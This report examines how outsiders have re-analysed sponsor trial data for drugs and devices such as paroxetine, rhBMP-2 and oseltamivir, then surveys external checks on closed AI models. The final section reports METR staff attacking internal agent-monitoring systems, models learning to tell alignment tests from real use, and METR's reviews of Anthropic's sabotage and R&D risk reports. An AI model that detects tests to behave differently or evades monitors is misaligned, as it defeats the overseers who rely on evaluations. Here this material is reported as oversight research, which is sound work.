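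Two members of the team complained publicly while the work was still going on. In *Inadequacy of remote desktop interface for independent reanalysis of data*, Jureidini and Nardo (2014) described a single window that outside software could not reach and that required them to enter several passwords repeatedly. Three weeks later, GSK's chief medical officer replied in *GlaxoSmithKline on its remote desktop interface for independent reanalysis* (Shannon, 2014). He apologized for the difficulties and said the company had launched the system to support further research that would advance medicine and patient care. Such a system may work well enough for running a new statistical model on a clean file, but it was badly suited to this check, which required comparing thousands of pages of forms with a list of coded events.

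The interface also prevented the team from making up packets of forms for several independent coders, which left fewer protections against one reader's bias. The 93 forms were not a random sample, so nobody can project the rate of missed events to the other 182 patients. Le Noury and colleagues ran no statistical tests on harms, saying they knew of no valid way to interpret such tests, and they accept that others could classify some of the suicidal cases differently.

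Critics could also question the team's impartiality. One author had been an expert witness for plaintiffs in cases about paroxetine, and a law firm had paid another to analyse GSK documents in a class action over Study 329. The authors disclosed both ties and acknowledged that doubts about the article had brought some of them together. Their best defence is that others can check the work. GSK's contract barred them from posting the patient-level data they had used to assess efficacy, but they published their code and a spreadsheet that shows GSK's coding of each adverse event beside their own. The same team might not get access today, because GSK now refuses requests where it sees a potential conflict of interest.

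#### GSK's answer and the journal's silence

GSK did not dispute the findings on suicidality. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Analysis of paroxetine trial sparks debate over access to trial data* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the findings fitted a long-standing view of antidepressants in young patients. Because clear warnings had been on the label for more than a decade, the company did not believe that the re-analysis affected patient safety. It also said that it had supplied the data.

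This is a fair answer on the suicide risk. Sasich (2015), a critic of the re-analysis, made a similar point in *Paroxetine and Study 329*, a letter to The BMJ, noting that the FDA's website had shown since 1998 that the drug's safety and effectiveness in children were unproven. A doctor who followed regulators did not need a re-analysis in 2015 to learn this. But a warning about suicide does not address the article's other claim, that paroxetine worked, and GSK neither defended nor withdrew that claim in its statement. Keller defended it in an email reported in The Brown Daily Herald's *Reanalysis of Paxil study sparks new round of criticism* (2015), standing by the original conclusions and citing two outside experts who thought the new analysis did not supersede them.

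The journal left the article unmarked for another ten years, until it attached an expression of concern on 30 September 2025. Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025) reports that this came three weeks after a lawyer sued the journal's owner and its publisher, Elsevier, for selling an article he called fraudulent. By then the paper had 451 citations, some favourable. The notice mentions that people have raised concerns but, as Doshi complained, does not specify them.

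In March 2026 a judge dismissed the suit because the lawyer had not shown that a journal article counts as a consumer good under the law he relied on. The ruling did not address whether the article was accurate, and the lawyer may file again. The journal's review was still open in April, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026).

In *Comparative efficacy of antidepressants for acute adolescent major depressive disorder*, Gong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) say that re-analyses have exposed serious reporting problems in influential trials, and they examine how older trials with poor data affected their own estimates. Researchers who pool trials can take such problems into account without waiting for a journal to issue a correction, so specialists may discount a discredited result while other readers still see the original article uncorrected.

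### rhBMP-2: two teams with the same data

When surgeons fuse vertebrae, they traditionally take bone from the patient's hip to bridge the gap. Medtronic's rhBMP-2, sold as Infuse, is a protein that stimulates bone growth and makes that graft unnecessary. Reports of the early trials, which Medtronic funded, described it as effective and very safe. In 2011 Carragee and colleagues wrote in The Spine Journal that the original industry-sponsored articles had reported no adverse events from the protein in 780 patients, and argued that complications were common. There was also concern about a cancer risk.

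In August 2011, Medtronic agreed to share its data through the YODA Project. It also provided $2.5 million for two independent reviews, according to the trade publication Orthopedics This Week. YODA issued an open call and chose teams at the University of York in England and Oregon Health & Science University. In December 2011 both teams received the same files, covering 17 trials and 2,091 patients. The files included protocols, internal reports and one trial that Medtronic stopped for commercial reasons. The teams also received 1,229 adverse event reports submitted to the FDA. A British NHS summary described this access as unprecedented.

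The arrangement kept the two teams apart from each other and from Medtronic. They agreed on common aims but wrote separate protocols, and each sent its questions to a YODA coordinator rather than to the company. A Medtronic representative did, however, take part in the peer review of the draft reports. Nobody who reviewed one team's draft could see the other's before publication. Both teams published in the Annals of Internal Medicine on 18 June 2013.

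Low, Ross and colleagues (2017) later compared the two reviews in *Comparison of two independent systematic reviews*. Their author list includes a member of each team and several of YODA's leaders. They write that the teams' funder had no financial interest in the product. They presumably mean Yale, but the money had come from Medtronic. The results give little reason to think this influenced either team, since neither team's findings favored the product.

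#### Where York and Oregon differed

Both teams pooled the same 11 randomised trials, and York added a twelfth, which Medtronic had not sponsored, to its analysis of benefits. The most important difference between them was how they handled the type of operation. York combined all the operations after finding no evidence that the protein's effect varied among them. Oregon analysed each type separately because surgeons consider them different procedures with different risks, and it found enough data only for fusion from the front of the spine and fusion from the back.

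The table gives the main results as ratios, with 95 percent intervals in brackets. A ratio above 1 means that fusion, or cancer, was more common with the protein than in the comparison group.

| Outcome | York | Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| Successful fusion at 24 months | 1.12 (1.02–1.23) | Front: 1.05 (0.88–1.24); back: 1.16 (0.96–1.41) |
| Cancer by 24 months | Not reported | 3.45 (1.98–6.00) |
| Cancer by 48 months | 1.98 (0.86–4.54) | 1.82 (0.84–3.95) |

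York concluded that the protein increased the rate of successful fusion. The Congress of Neurological Surgeons' *rhBMP-2 increases fusion rates* quotes the increase as 12 percent. Oregon reported no consistent difference, although York's estimate lies between Oregon's two. Oregon split the trials by type of operation, so each comparison had fewer patients and a wider interval, and both intervals include 1. The teams had much the same evidence about fusion but disagreed about whether it was reasonable to combine different operations.

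The cancer results differ because of the follow-up time. At 48 months the two estimates are close, and both could be due to chance. Only Oregon reported a result at 24 months, when the risk appeared to be more than three times as high. It advised caution because the cases involved many types of cancer. The absolute risk was low in both reviews. Someone who read only one review would have come away with either inconclusive evidence (York) or a significant increase with a caveat (Oregon).

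The York and Oregon teams' findings on whether patients felt better were closer to each other than to Medtronic's early articles. York found that patients given the protein had more pain soon after surgery and less from six months onwards, but it considered the later improvement too small to matter clinically. Oregon found a clearer benefit for operations from the front than from the back. It concluded that the protein had "no proven clinical advantage over bone graft" and might cause important harms.

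The Oregon team also examined the original articles and, Healio (2013) reported, found reporting bias in the early Medtronic-financed studies. Fu, Selph and colleagues (2013), in *Effectiveness and harms of recombinant human bone morphogenetic protein-2 in spine fusion*, wrote that earlier disclosure of all the data would have informed doctors and the public better than those articles did. They also acknowledged that the trials had recorded harms poorly, that the people who assessed outcomes knew which treatment each patient had received, and that no trial was truly independent of industry. Re-analysis could not remove these limits, and even access to every file could not reveal complications that the investigators never recorded.

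#### How people used the two answers

A Medtronic representative was among the peer reviewers, so the company had a say before publication. Afterwards, people who favoured the product could find support in the results. The benefits in the reviews were far more modest than the early articles had suggested, so Orthopedics This Week was too generous in concluding that "Infuse works in certain patients" and that the field was back where it had been before The Spine Journal's criticism. Its conclusion had some basis, though, since Low and colleagues accept that York's fusion result could support using the protein in selected patients at high risk of the bones not joining. They add that they disagreed among themselves about how to interpret the two reviews.

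That disagreement is the best argument for paying for two teams. If Medtronic had commissioned only one, nobody could have separated what the data showed from that team's choices. The drawback is cost. The re-analysts of Study 329 had no dedicated grant and read a third of the forms, while the rhBMP-2 teams had money, staff and the files on their own computers, and finished their draft reports in about eight months. A sponsor under public attack may pay for that, but it has much less reason to do so when nobody is disputing its claim.

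### TORCH, SMART-AF and rosiglitazone

TORCH was a large GSK trial of an inhaler that combined two drugs for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a progressive lung condition. The CSDR re-analysis that Siebert and colleagues cite suggested that the reported effect was too large. This is a milder finding than the one on Study 329, because an inhaler can work less well than its sponsor reported and still be worth prescribing.

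SMART-AF tested a Johnson & Johnson catheter for treating atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, by destroying small areas of heart tissue. Its re-analysis through YODA is the only one of the five cases in which outsiders simply confirmed what the sponsor had published.

The safety of rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug GSK sold as Avandia, had been disputed since a 2007 meta-analysis of summary results linked it to heart attacks. GSK maintained that the drug did not raise the overall risk to the heart. *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data* (Wallach et al., 2020) used patient-level data from 33 GSK trials, obtained through CSDR. It found that the odds of a combined outcome of heart attack, heart failure or death were about a third higher on rosiglitazone. The increase was clearest for heart failure. The estimate for heart attacks also showed an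 increase but was compatible with no effect.

"Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data" (BMJ, 2020) reported more heart attacks and fewer cardiovascular deaths in the patient-level data than in GlaxoSmithKline's summaries of the same trials. Anyone who had pooled the summaries, whether to criticize or defend the diabetes drug, had used the wrong counts. But European regulators had suspended the drug ten years earlier, so the better counts came too late to affect most patients.

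### Have replications supported the originals?

In an April 2024 talk, YODA's Joseph Ross said one of the project's achievements was that replication studies "have supported – not undermined" the original trials. He also said that nobody had used the data to publish a spurious safety finding that attracted unwarranted attention, which companies often fear when they consider sharing data.

The re-analyses of Study 329, TORCH and rosiglitazone all used GSK's data and came through GSK's own system or CSDR, so they do not contradict this statement, which is about YODA. (Ross was himself an author of the rosiglitazone study.) SMART-AF supports the statement, as do the three trials whose results Siebert's team confirmed using data obtained through YODA. Judging by these few trials, the statement is accurate for Johnson & Johnson's data.

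Ross's statement does not fit YODA's first project. Medtronic had wanted outsiders to replicate its rhBMP-2 results, but the two reviews undermined the early articles. Ross may have left the reviews out because they pooled many trials instead of repeating one, or because he was talking only about the Johnson & Johnson partnership. Either reason is sensible, but the statement still omits the only YODA project that set out to test a claim already in serious dispute.

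The difference between the platforms could have several causes. Johnson & Johnson may analyse its trials more carefully than GSK did in the 1990s, when it ran Study 329. YODA's applicants may also never have tested a claim as widely distrusted as Study 329's. These cases aren't enough to distinguish between the explanations, because each platform's results come almost entirely from one company. A fair comparison would take claims of similar age and notoriety from both companies, and nobody seems to have made one.

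### What the overturned claims had in common

Critics had publicly challenged Study 329, rhBMP-2 and rosiglitazone for years before outsiders obtained the patient-level data, so it is hard to credit controlled access with discovering the problems. Access replaced arguments about what the sponsor might be hiding with specific numbers, such as 11 suicidal patients instead of five. These cases also don't show that suspicion is a reliable way to identify bad claims, because people seldom re-analyse claims that nobody doubts.

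Of the claims re-examined, only the efficacy claim in Study 329 depended on changed outcomes, and some kinds of check would have missed the change. Repeating the article's own analysis, the method Naudet's team used, would probably have reproduced the four favourable outcomes and been recorded as a success. Working from the protocol, as Siebert's re-analyst did, would have shown no benefit on the two primary outcomes. An outsider trying to detect changed outcomes therefore needs the dated protocol more than the sponsor's code.

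All three disputes involved harms, but the systematic samples provide almost no information about harms because they tested primary outcomes, which usually measure whether a treatment works. A high confirmation rate on those outcomes can coexist with poor reporting of side effects. Harms are also harder to check. Researchers define the primary outcome in advance and measure it in every patient, whereas an adverse event reaches a published table only after an investigator describes it, a coder chooses a term for it and an author decides to include it. In Study 329, the totals changed at each of these steps. A team with only the company's coded file could have added up every column correctly and still seen "emotional lability" where the investigator had described a suicide attempt.

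## Disclosures outside the platforms: regulators, information requests and journals

Most of the evidence against the Study 329 article became public because of a lawsuit, before the re-analysts used GSK's system. Outsiders have examined other claims after a regulator released documents, a court set a deadline or a journal editor asked for the data before accepting a paper. In these cases, the sponsors had much less say over who looked at the evidence.

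### Oseltamivir and the unpublished trials

Oseltamivir, which Roche sells as Tamiflu, is an antiviral drug for influenza. Governments stockpiled it in case of a pandemic, expecting it to prevent serious illness as well as shorten a fever. Britain alone spent more than £400 million. Much of the evidence that it prevented serious illness came from a 2003 article by Laurent Kaiser and colleagues, some of them Roche employees. The article pooled ten company trials and reported that the drug cut both chest complications and hospital admissions by more than half. Only two of the ten trials had appeared in full in journals. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, relied on the article in its 2006 review. In 2009 Keiji Hayashi, a Japanese paediatrician, pointed out that the Cochrane reviewers had never seen the other eight trials.

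The reviewers asked Roche for the data, but the company wanted them to sign a confidentiality agreement. They turned to the EMA, which had begun releasing trial documents on request in late 2010. *Restoring invisible and abandoned trials* (Doshi, 2013) credits this policy with producing the oseltamivir reports. Roche did control part of the access, but it handed over the full reports without conditions in 2013, under pressure from a long public campaign by The BMJ.

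The new Cochrane review, led by Tom Jefferson, came out in April 2014. It used the clinical study reports of 20 oseltamivir trials instead of the journal articles. In adults, the drug shortened the time to relief of symptoms by about 17 hours, from 7 days to 6.3. It made no detectable difference to hospital admissions. Investigators reported pneumonia one percentage point less often in patients taking the drug, but the effect was not significant in the five trials that used a detailed diagnostic form, and no report contained laboratory confirmation. About one patient in 22 vomited because of the drug. The review also found 55 percent fewer cases of symptomatic influenza among people who took the drug before falling ill.

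On this evidence, oseltamivir had a modest effect on symptoms and no demonstrated effect on hospital admissions. The claim that it reduced admissions had been a large part of the case for stockpiling it. In 2017 the World Health Organization moved the drug from the core to the complementary part of its list of essential medicines.

In 2015 Joanna Dobson and colleagues challenged the Cochrane reading with a pooled analysis of patient-level data from Roche's trials, with funding from a foundation that Roche had supported. Among patients with confirmed influenza, those on the drug had fewer hospital admissions (0.6 against 1.7 percent) and fewer chest complications that needed antibiotics. The Cochrane team had counted everyone who entered the trials with flu-like symptoms, because doctors usually prescribe before they have a test result and because the drug might affect the antibody test that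 confirmed infection. As with the York and Oregon reviews of Medtronic's protein, two competent teams made different choices and got different answers. A larger analysis of outpatients with confirmed influenza, by Ryan Hanula and colleagues in 2023, found no clear reduction in admissions. This favours the Cochrane conclusion, although the confidence interval does not rule out a useful benefit.

Most of the trials were missing from the literature. The Cochrane team used the study reports to cover those trials and showed that the earlier claim was weak, without needing patient-level data.

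### What the European regulator publishes

The EMA later went from answering requests for trial reports to publishing them routinely. It adopted the policy in October 2014 and opened a public website two years later. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Clinical data publication*, the site normally contains the company's overview and summary of its evidence, the clinical study reports, and appendices with the protocol, a sample case report form and the statistical methods. The policy covers both successful and failed applications. Readers must register and accept terms of use, but no panel reviews a proposal and no sponsor can veto access.

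Companies can propose redactions to protect patients or trade secrets, but must justify those made for commercial reasons. The agency considers clinical data generally not commercially confidential. Vivli's contract, by contrast, treats the protocols and reports that a company provides as confidential.

The policy's main weakness has been a long break in publication. The agency stopped publishing at the end of 2018, when it was moving from London to Amsterdam because of Brexit, and the pandemic prolonged the break for everything except Covid-19 products. It resumed with new active substances that its committee assessed from September 2023. The European Medicines Agency (2023) said in a webinar that year that it had no plan to ask for reports on medicines authorised during the suspension, so outsiders cannot expect routine publication for new drugs from a period of nearly five years.

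Quigley (2024), in *Revised Scope and updated Toolkit*, set out the next expansion of coverage, which added other new marketing applications and major new uses of existing medicines from the second quarter of 2025, but left out generics and biosimilars (close copies of biological drugs). The European Medicines Agency's *Key figures in 2025* reports that the agency completed this step and published 5,370 documents, totalling more than 2.4 million pages, from 92 regulatory procedures that year.

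The European Medicines Agency's 2014 policy envisaged a second phase in which the agency would also publish patient-level data. That phase had not entered into force by October 2024, and the agency had set no date for it, according to its *Application of EMA's transparency principles to the clinical study data proof-of-concept pilot* (2024). People and organisations in the EU can ask for the patient listings attached to a study report. The agency refuses these requests while it is assessing the medicine, and otherwise releases the listings only after anonymising them. The company has five working days to justify any redactions it wants.

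Requests for documents are seldom refused outright, but many are delayed. In 2025 the European Medicines Agency received 732, gave full or partial access in 309 cases and refused 14. Another 421 were in a queue and had not been started. Drug companies made 336 of the year's requests and academics 137. Rival companies, which the platforms largely exclude, are thus the heaviest users of the public route. Some of them are presumably looking for commercial intelligence rather than errors, but a competitor that finds an error has a strong incentive to publicise it.

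A separate EU law, the Clinical Trials Regulation, also requires sponsors to post summary results of trials, but compliance has been poor. Bruckner (2026), in *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting*, cites a study that found half of European drug trials in violation. Twenty health groups wrote to the agency in June 2026, and it announced measures in July. Bruckner, who campaigns for trial transparency, judged in November that the agency had started to carry them out.

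### The Pfizer vaccine documents

The largest recent American disclosure came through the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request records from a federal agency. A group of doctors and scientists sued the FDA for the documents behind its approval of Pfizer and BioNTech's Covid-19 vaccine. The agency had 329,000 pages and proposed to redact and release 500 a month, which would have taken until 2076, according to AllSides' *FDA Asks Court for 55 Years to Fully Release Pfizer COVID-19 Vaccine* (2021). In January 2022 the judge ordered it to release 55,000 a month instead.

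In *Replicating science*, the statistician Kaiser Fung (2026) describes how he, Peter Doshi, Mark Jones and Linda Wastila used the files to try to reproduce the vaccine trial's six-month results. Those results appeared in the New England Journal of Medicine in September 2021 and put the vaccine's efficacy at 91 percent. The release was vast and disorganised, but it contained both the data sets and the company's programs for producing the tables. The team chose several important tables on effectiveness and safety, worked through the programs line by line, and reproduced almost all of the numbers. They published their paper in October 2026.

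The result favours Pfizer, and it comes from people with no wish to flatter the company. Doshi had publicly questioned the vaccine trials since 2020. But the check is the narrowest kind, because the team reran the sponsor's code on the sponsor's file.

The team could not reproduce one well-known chart, which shows Covid-19 cases accumulating day by day in the vaccine and placebo groups. The programs they found group the follow-up time into longer periods, but the chart needs daily counts. The missing program may never have reached the FDA, or it may be somewhere in the release. Its absence is not evidence that the chart is wrong.

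The team then tried to calculate the vaccine's efficacy against hospital admission, which the article had not reported. The files recorded 43 Covid-19 hospitalisations but only 31 serious cases. Fung suggests that hospitals may have admitted some patients whose illness was not serious. That is plausible, because the trial's definition of severe disease required more than an ordinary hospital stay, such as respiratory failure or admission to intensive care. But the team could not confirm it from the files. Someone who had worked on the trial could probably have settled the question quickly, but a team working from released documents may have nobody to ask, whereas researchers using YODA or Vivli can send questions to the sponsor.

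Unlike most platform users, these researchers also had the code. The team has now published annotated copies of the programs, so a third group can repeat the work without applying to anyone.

### Editors who ask for the data before publication

A journal has more leverage over a research team before it accepts a paper than anyone has afterwards. John Carlisle, an anaesthetist and an editor of the journal Anaesthesia, used that leverage to look for false data. *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020) covers all 526 randomised trials submitted between February 2017 and March 2020. He had a spreadsheet with a row for each patient for 153 of the trials, and only the manuscript and other documents, such as the protocol, for the rest. He called a trial a "zombie" if he thought the false data were bad enough to force a retraction.

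| | Trials | False data found | Classed as zombie |
|---|---|---|---|
| With patient-level data | 153 | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |
| Without patient-level data | 373 | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |

Carlisle coloured the spreadsheet cells by value and sorted the columns in different ways to look for copied blocks, repeated sequences and impossible values. One trial's file had 536 rows, and he saw the copying only when he sorted them by age, height and weight. He had already edited that paper through five revisions, and the journal had published it. Another trial's authors explained that an uncredited medical student had made the data up.

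The gap between 44 and 2 percent exaggerates how much the spreadsheets helped, because Carlisle did not request them at random. Until early 2019 he requested them only when he was already suspicious. After that, the journal routinely requested them from authors in seven countries that submitted many trials, including China, Egypt and Japan.

Comparing submissions before and after the policy change avoids part of this problem. Carlisle found false data in 4 percent of all submissions before the change and in 29 percent afterwards. Among submissions from mainland China, the count rose from 4 of 47 to 23 of 49. The earlier trials probably contained many problems that nobody could see from the manuscripts, since it is unlikely that authors suddenly began inventing data in March 2019.

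The percentages still depend on one person's judgment. Carlisle acknowledges this, and says he was more willing to condemn a trial if its authors had submitted a bad one before. His category of false data also includes wrong calculations, which can be honest mistakes. *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values*, a study of trials in spine surgery, argues that only an investigation can establish why data are unreliable. The Anaesthesia figures therefore measure how often a careful editor stopped trusting the data, not how often fraud occurred. They are also weak evidence about drug companies, since half of the spreadsheets had fewer than 90 rows and the trials that support a drug's approval are usually much larger.

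Carlisle's method still matters for company trials because it tests whether the data are believable. The re-analysts in the systematic samples mostly accepted the sponsor's file and checked whether the conclusion followed from it. Some of Carlisle's tests used the order of the rows, so a platform that reorders patients or changes their dates to protect privacy could remove the patterns he was looking for.

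*Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2024) later followed 68 trials that the same journal sent for review. Authors supplied patient-level data for 59 (87 percent). Siebert's team got data for 16 percent of the trials it asked about and Bergeat's for 3 percent, but both teams asked after publication, when authors had nothing to gain by agreeing. Only 24 of the 68 teams clearly provided code.

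The request alone prompted six teams to report errors in their own papers that nobody had pointed out to them. Another team withdrew its paper without sending any data. The six reports are some of the best evidence that people take more care when they expect others to see their data, which may be how the trial platforms do much of their good.

### The regulator's own analysis

In the United States, the main check on a new drug's trials is the FDA's review, which takes place before most outsiders have heard of the drug. A company that applies for approval must give the FDA the patient-level data in a standard electronic format. The agency's statisticians rerun the main analyses, try others and examine how much the results depend on patients with missing data. Its inspectors can compare the submitted data with hospital records. After approving a drug, the FDA publishes its reviewers' reports.

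Published re-analyses covered perhaps one platform trial in 800, but this low rate seems less alarming given the FDA's own checks. Trials behind US drug approvals are checked far more often if the FDA's work counts, and it should, because the agency is separate from the sponsor. Companies also know in advance that the FDA will check these trials.

Europe has relied more on the companies' own analyses. Applicants normally send summaries to the European Medicines Agency (EMA), or patient listings as PDFs that are awkward to analyse, according to the agency's *Use of clinical study data in medicine evaluation*. Since 2022 the EMA has run a pilot in which companies volunteer the data in usable form. Psarelli (2025), in *Follow-up on the clinical study data pilot*, counted ten applications by June 2025. In an interim survey, 83 percent of the participants who answered saw some benefit for assessment,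 such as fewer questions to the company or a better understanding of the results. They also reported a shortage of statistical programmers. The EMA's *Proof-of-concept pilot on using data from clinical studies in medicines evaluation* notes that the European Commission's proposal for new pharmaceutical legislation foresaw routine submission of such data with every initial application.

A regulator's review does not necessarily correct what doctors read. An FDA reviewer judged Study 329 a failure in 2002, but the journal article carried no notice of the problem for another 23 years. The FDA had Roche state on the oseltamivir label that the drug had not been shown to prevent serious bacterial complications, while another US agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, cited the pooled Roche article as evidence that the drug reduced complications.

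Erick Turner, a former FDA reviewer, and colleagues measured this gap in 2008 for 12 antidepressants. The FDA had judged 38 of 74 trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Journals never published 22 of the other 36 trials, published three as negative and presented 11 as positive. The FDA had therefore judged only 37 of the 48 trials that journals presented as positive, or 77 percent, to be so. That is lower than the perfect scores in the completed systematic samples, and refusals to share data cannot explain the difference, because the FDA had every file. The trials are old, though, and antidepressants may be an unusually bad case.

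Regulators can also keep their own findings from the public. In May 2026 a government spokesman confirmed a New York Times report that FDA officials had blocked several studies by the agency's scientists, which found that serious side effects of Covid-19 and shingles vaccines were very rare. According to ASCP's *FDA Officials Block Publication Of Studies Supporting Safety Of COVID-19, Shingles Vaccines* (2026), the scientists had to withdraw two papers that journals had already accepted. Blumenthal (2026), a US senator, raised the matter in a letter to the FDA's commissioner. The studies used ordinary patient records rather than trial data, so they did not re-analyse a sponsor's claim. But the same officials decide what the FDA publishes about trials, so a regulator's access to all the data does not guarantee that the public will learn what it finds.

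### Selection and privacy

People investigated oseltamivir because a reader had noticed the missing trials, and the Pfizer vaccine because billions of people were taking it. Neither was chosen at random, and the results differed. The antidepressant trials and the later Anaesthesia submissions come closer to a complete count, but the antidepressant trials cover a single class of older drugs, and the Anaesthesia submissions are mostly small trials from outside industry. Comparing these cases with the platforms' record is therefore not a fair basis for concluding that sponsors hide their worst trials behind access panels.

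The public routes have also been slow. Nearly five years passed between Hayashi's comment and the full Cochrane review, and almost as long between the judge's order and the paper on Pfizer's trial. A team that applies to YODA can hope to start work in a couple of months, without a lawyer or a newspaper campaign. But the public routes let researchers check different claims, including some whose sponsors would not have agreed to a check, and they release documents that anyone can then use.

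Patients bear most of the risk of open release. *Showcasing EMA's Clinical Data Publication and use by researchers* (Henry-Eude, 2025) lists factors that make trial participants easier to identify, including a rare disease, a small number of participants and few hospitals. In a trial of 40 children at three hospitals, a neighbour might need only a child's age, sex and month of admission to identify them. Nobody can recall a file once it is on the internet, whereas a platform can cut off a user who breaks the rules. Redaction reduces the risk but also removes details that a re-analyst may need, which is why the EMA makes companies publish a report on how they anonymised each package and how much less useful this made the data.

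Study reports are safer to publish than patient-level files because they consist largely of group results, and for oseltamivir they were sufficient. Fabricated rows are visible only in the patient-level file, but editors can check for them without releasing the file publicly. Anaesthesia's editors found most of the false data by using spreadsheets that authors sent in confidence, without publishing any patient's record.

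## Outside checks of closed AI models so far

No developer of closed AI models is known to take part in a shared platform where outsiders can apply to test the models. Each developer decides who gets more access than a paying customer. By late 2026, a few evaluators had worked inside the companies for weeks at a time, but most researchers were still sending prompts to a public interface and tallying the responses.

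### What each kind of access allows

| Access | Who grants it | What outsiders can measure | Who may review or delay publication | Can a second team repeat the work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The developer, to any customer | Behaviour of released models | Normally nobody | While the same version stays available |
| Researcher programme | The developer, on application | Mostly the same, at lower cost | Normally nobody | While the same version stays available |
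| Pre-release testing | The developer, by invitation | Behaviour of unreleased versions | The developer, on terms that vary | Not if the tested version never comes out |
| Government testing | The developer, by voluntary agreement | The same, with specialist knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks | The institute and the developer | Seldom, since much of it stays private |
| Work inside the company | The developer, by invitation | Internal records, monitoring systems, staff accounts | The developer may redact | Only with a new invitation |
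| Secure environment for weights | No developer is known to offer one generally | Weights and internal activations | No common rule | Untested |

Anyone with an account can test a released model and publish the results without the developer's approval, although the terms of use forbid some kinds of probing and the developer can close the account. Such tests measure behaviour, such as how often a model gives a false answer, but can't show which part of the training caused that behaviour.

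A model may also behave differently in a test than in use. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has carried out many of the best-documented outside checks. In METR's *Notes*, a series of short research updates, Uzay Girit and colleagues had AI agents explore 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as people intend) and 36 tests of capability. They found in November 2026 that recent models were increasingly able to distinguish the two kinds, often because the setting looked fake. A low rate of deception on an alignment test is weaker evidence if the model could tell what the test was for.

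Researcher programmes mainly make closed models cheaper to use. In 2025, OpenAI's programme offered up to $1,000 of credit, which helps with a large experiment, but researchers still use the same interface as everyone else.

Evaluators who test a model before release may see a version without its usual safeguards, or read reasoning that customers can't see, but they need an invitation from the developer. Of the 15 model reports in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, the 12 on closed models were all partnerships with the developers. METR worked without the company's involvement on the other three, which covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download.

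Donors cover METR's costs, and it takes no payment for this work, although companies give it access and free tokens (the units of text that customers pay for). According to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. A developer therefore has little financial influence over METR but can decline to invite METR back.

METR's staff have also worked inside the companies. One of them spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and METR reported several new vulnerabilities in March 2026. One employee each from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August and also found weaknesses. OpenAI told METR it had patched those affecting its live systems, but METR had not evaluated that claim, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers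 Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026).

On 15 October Anthropic announced a broader arrangement, reported in the security trade press by Abdullahi (2026), *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*. Six METR staff received company hardware, a place to work and almost the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to a Japanese news article by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*.

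These arrangements cover a handful of people chosen by the company. A secure research environment could let many more study a model's weights and activations (the numbers a model computes internally as it handles a prompt). In 2024 OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, tested such an environment with Anthropic and the British government's AI institute, but the model was GPT-2, whose weights were already public. A developer asked to place its weights within an outsider's reach would naturally worry about theft, and could reasonably cite an incident that METR disclosed in August 2026. Attackers had stolen one of METR's access keys for public models and had later probed its public systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

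### Reviews of Anthropic's safety claims

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and it asks METR to review the argument with access to non-public material. These reviews are the clearest examples of outsiders checking a closed-model developer's safety claims.

For the first one, METR (2025) received redacted and unredacted drafts of the report and obtained more evidence in writing and in conversation. This led to several revisions of both the report and the review. The revisions probably improved the report, but they make it harder to tell how good Anthropic's case was before the review. METR acknowledged that its methods would not work against a developer that tried to game the review.

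A later report covered the risk of sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4.6. In March 2026, METR (2026) judged the report's evidence generally clear. In the full review, METR (2026), which had read the unredacted text, also assessed Anthropic's redactions against four criteria.

The next review was less favorable to Anthropic. In its February 2026 risk report, the company argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development, based partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. The survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and other evidence since the model's release supported that conclusion. It said it would probably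 have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone, which a tally of confirmed conclusions would not show.

Readers could not have made the same judgment themselves because, as METR (2026) noted in its updated review, the report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal test suites and the survey itself. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

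#### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described a significant speed-up of the company's research from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less definite, with a central estimate of just under two. The company thought that estimate more likely too high than too low, but also found a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

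The public sentence was not false, but it turned an uncertain estimate close to a threshold into a statement that Anthropic had not reached it, and only someone who saw the private version could notice. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

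Others had tried to estimate the effect from published figures. In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. Kwa argued that, under standard economic assumptions, this implied that coding agents alone more than doubled what individual researchers could do. Some colleagues at METR disagreed. The estimate also concerns individual productivity, and a researcher who works twice as fast may still have to wait for the same training run.

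#### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR then examined the question directly from 12 August to 29 October, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and holding about 15 interviews. Its staff saw internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They did not ask to try the unreleased models.

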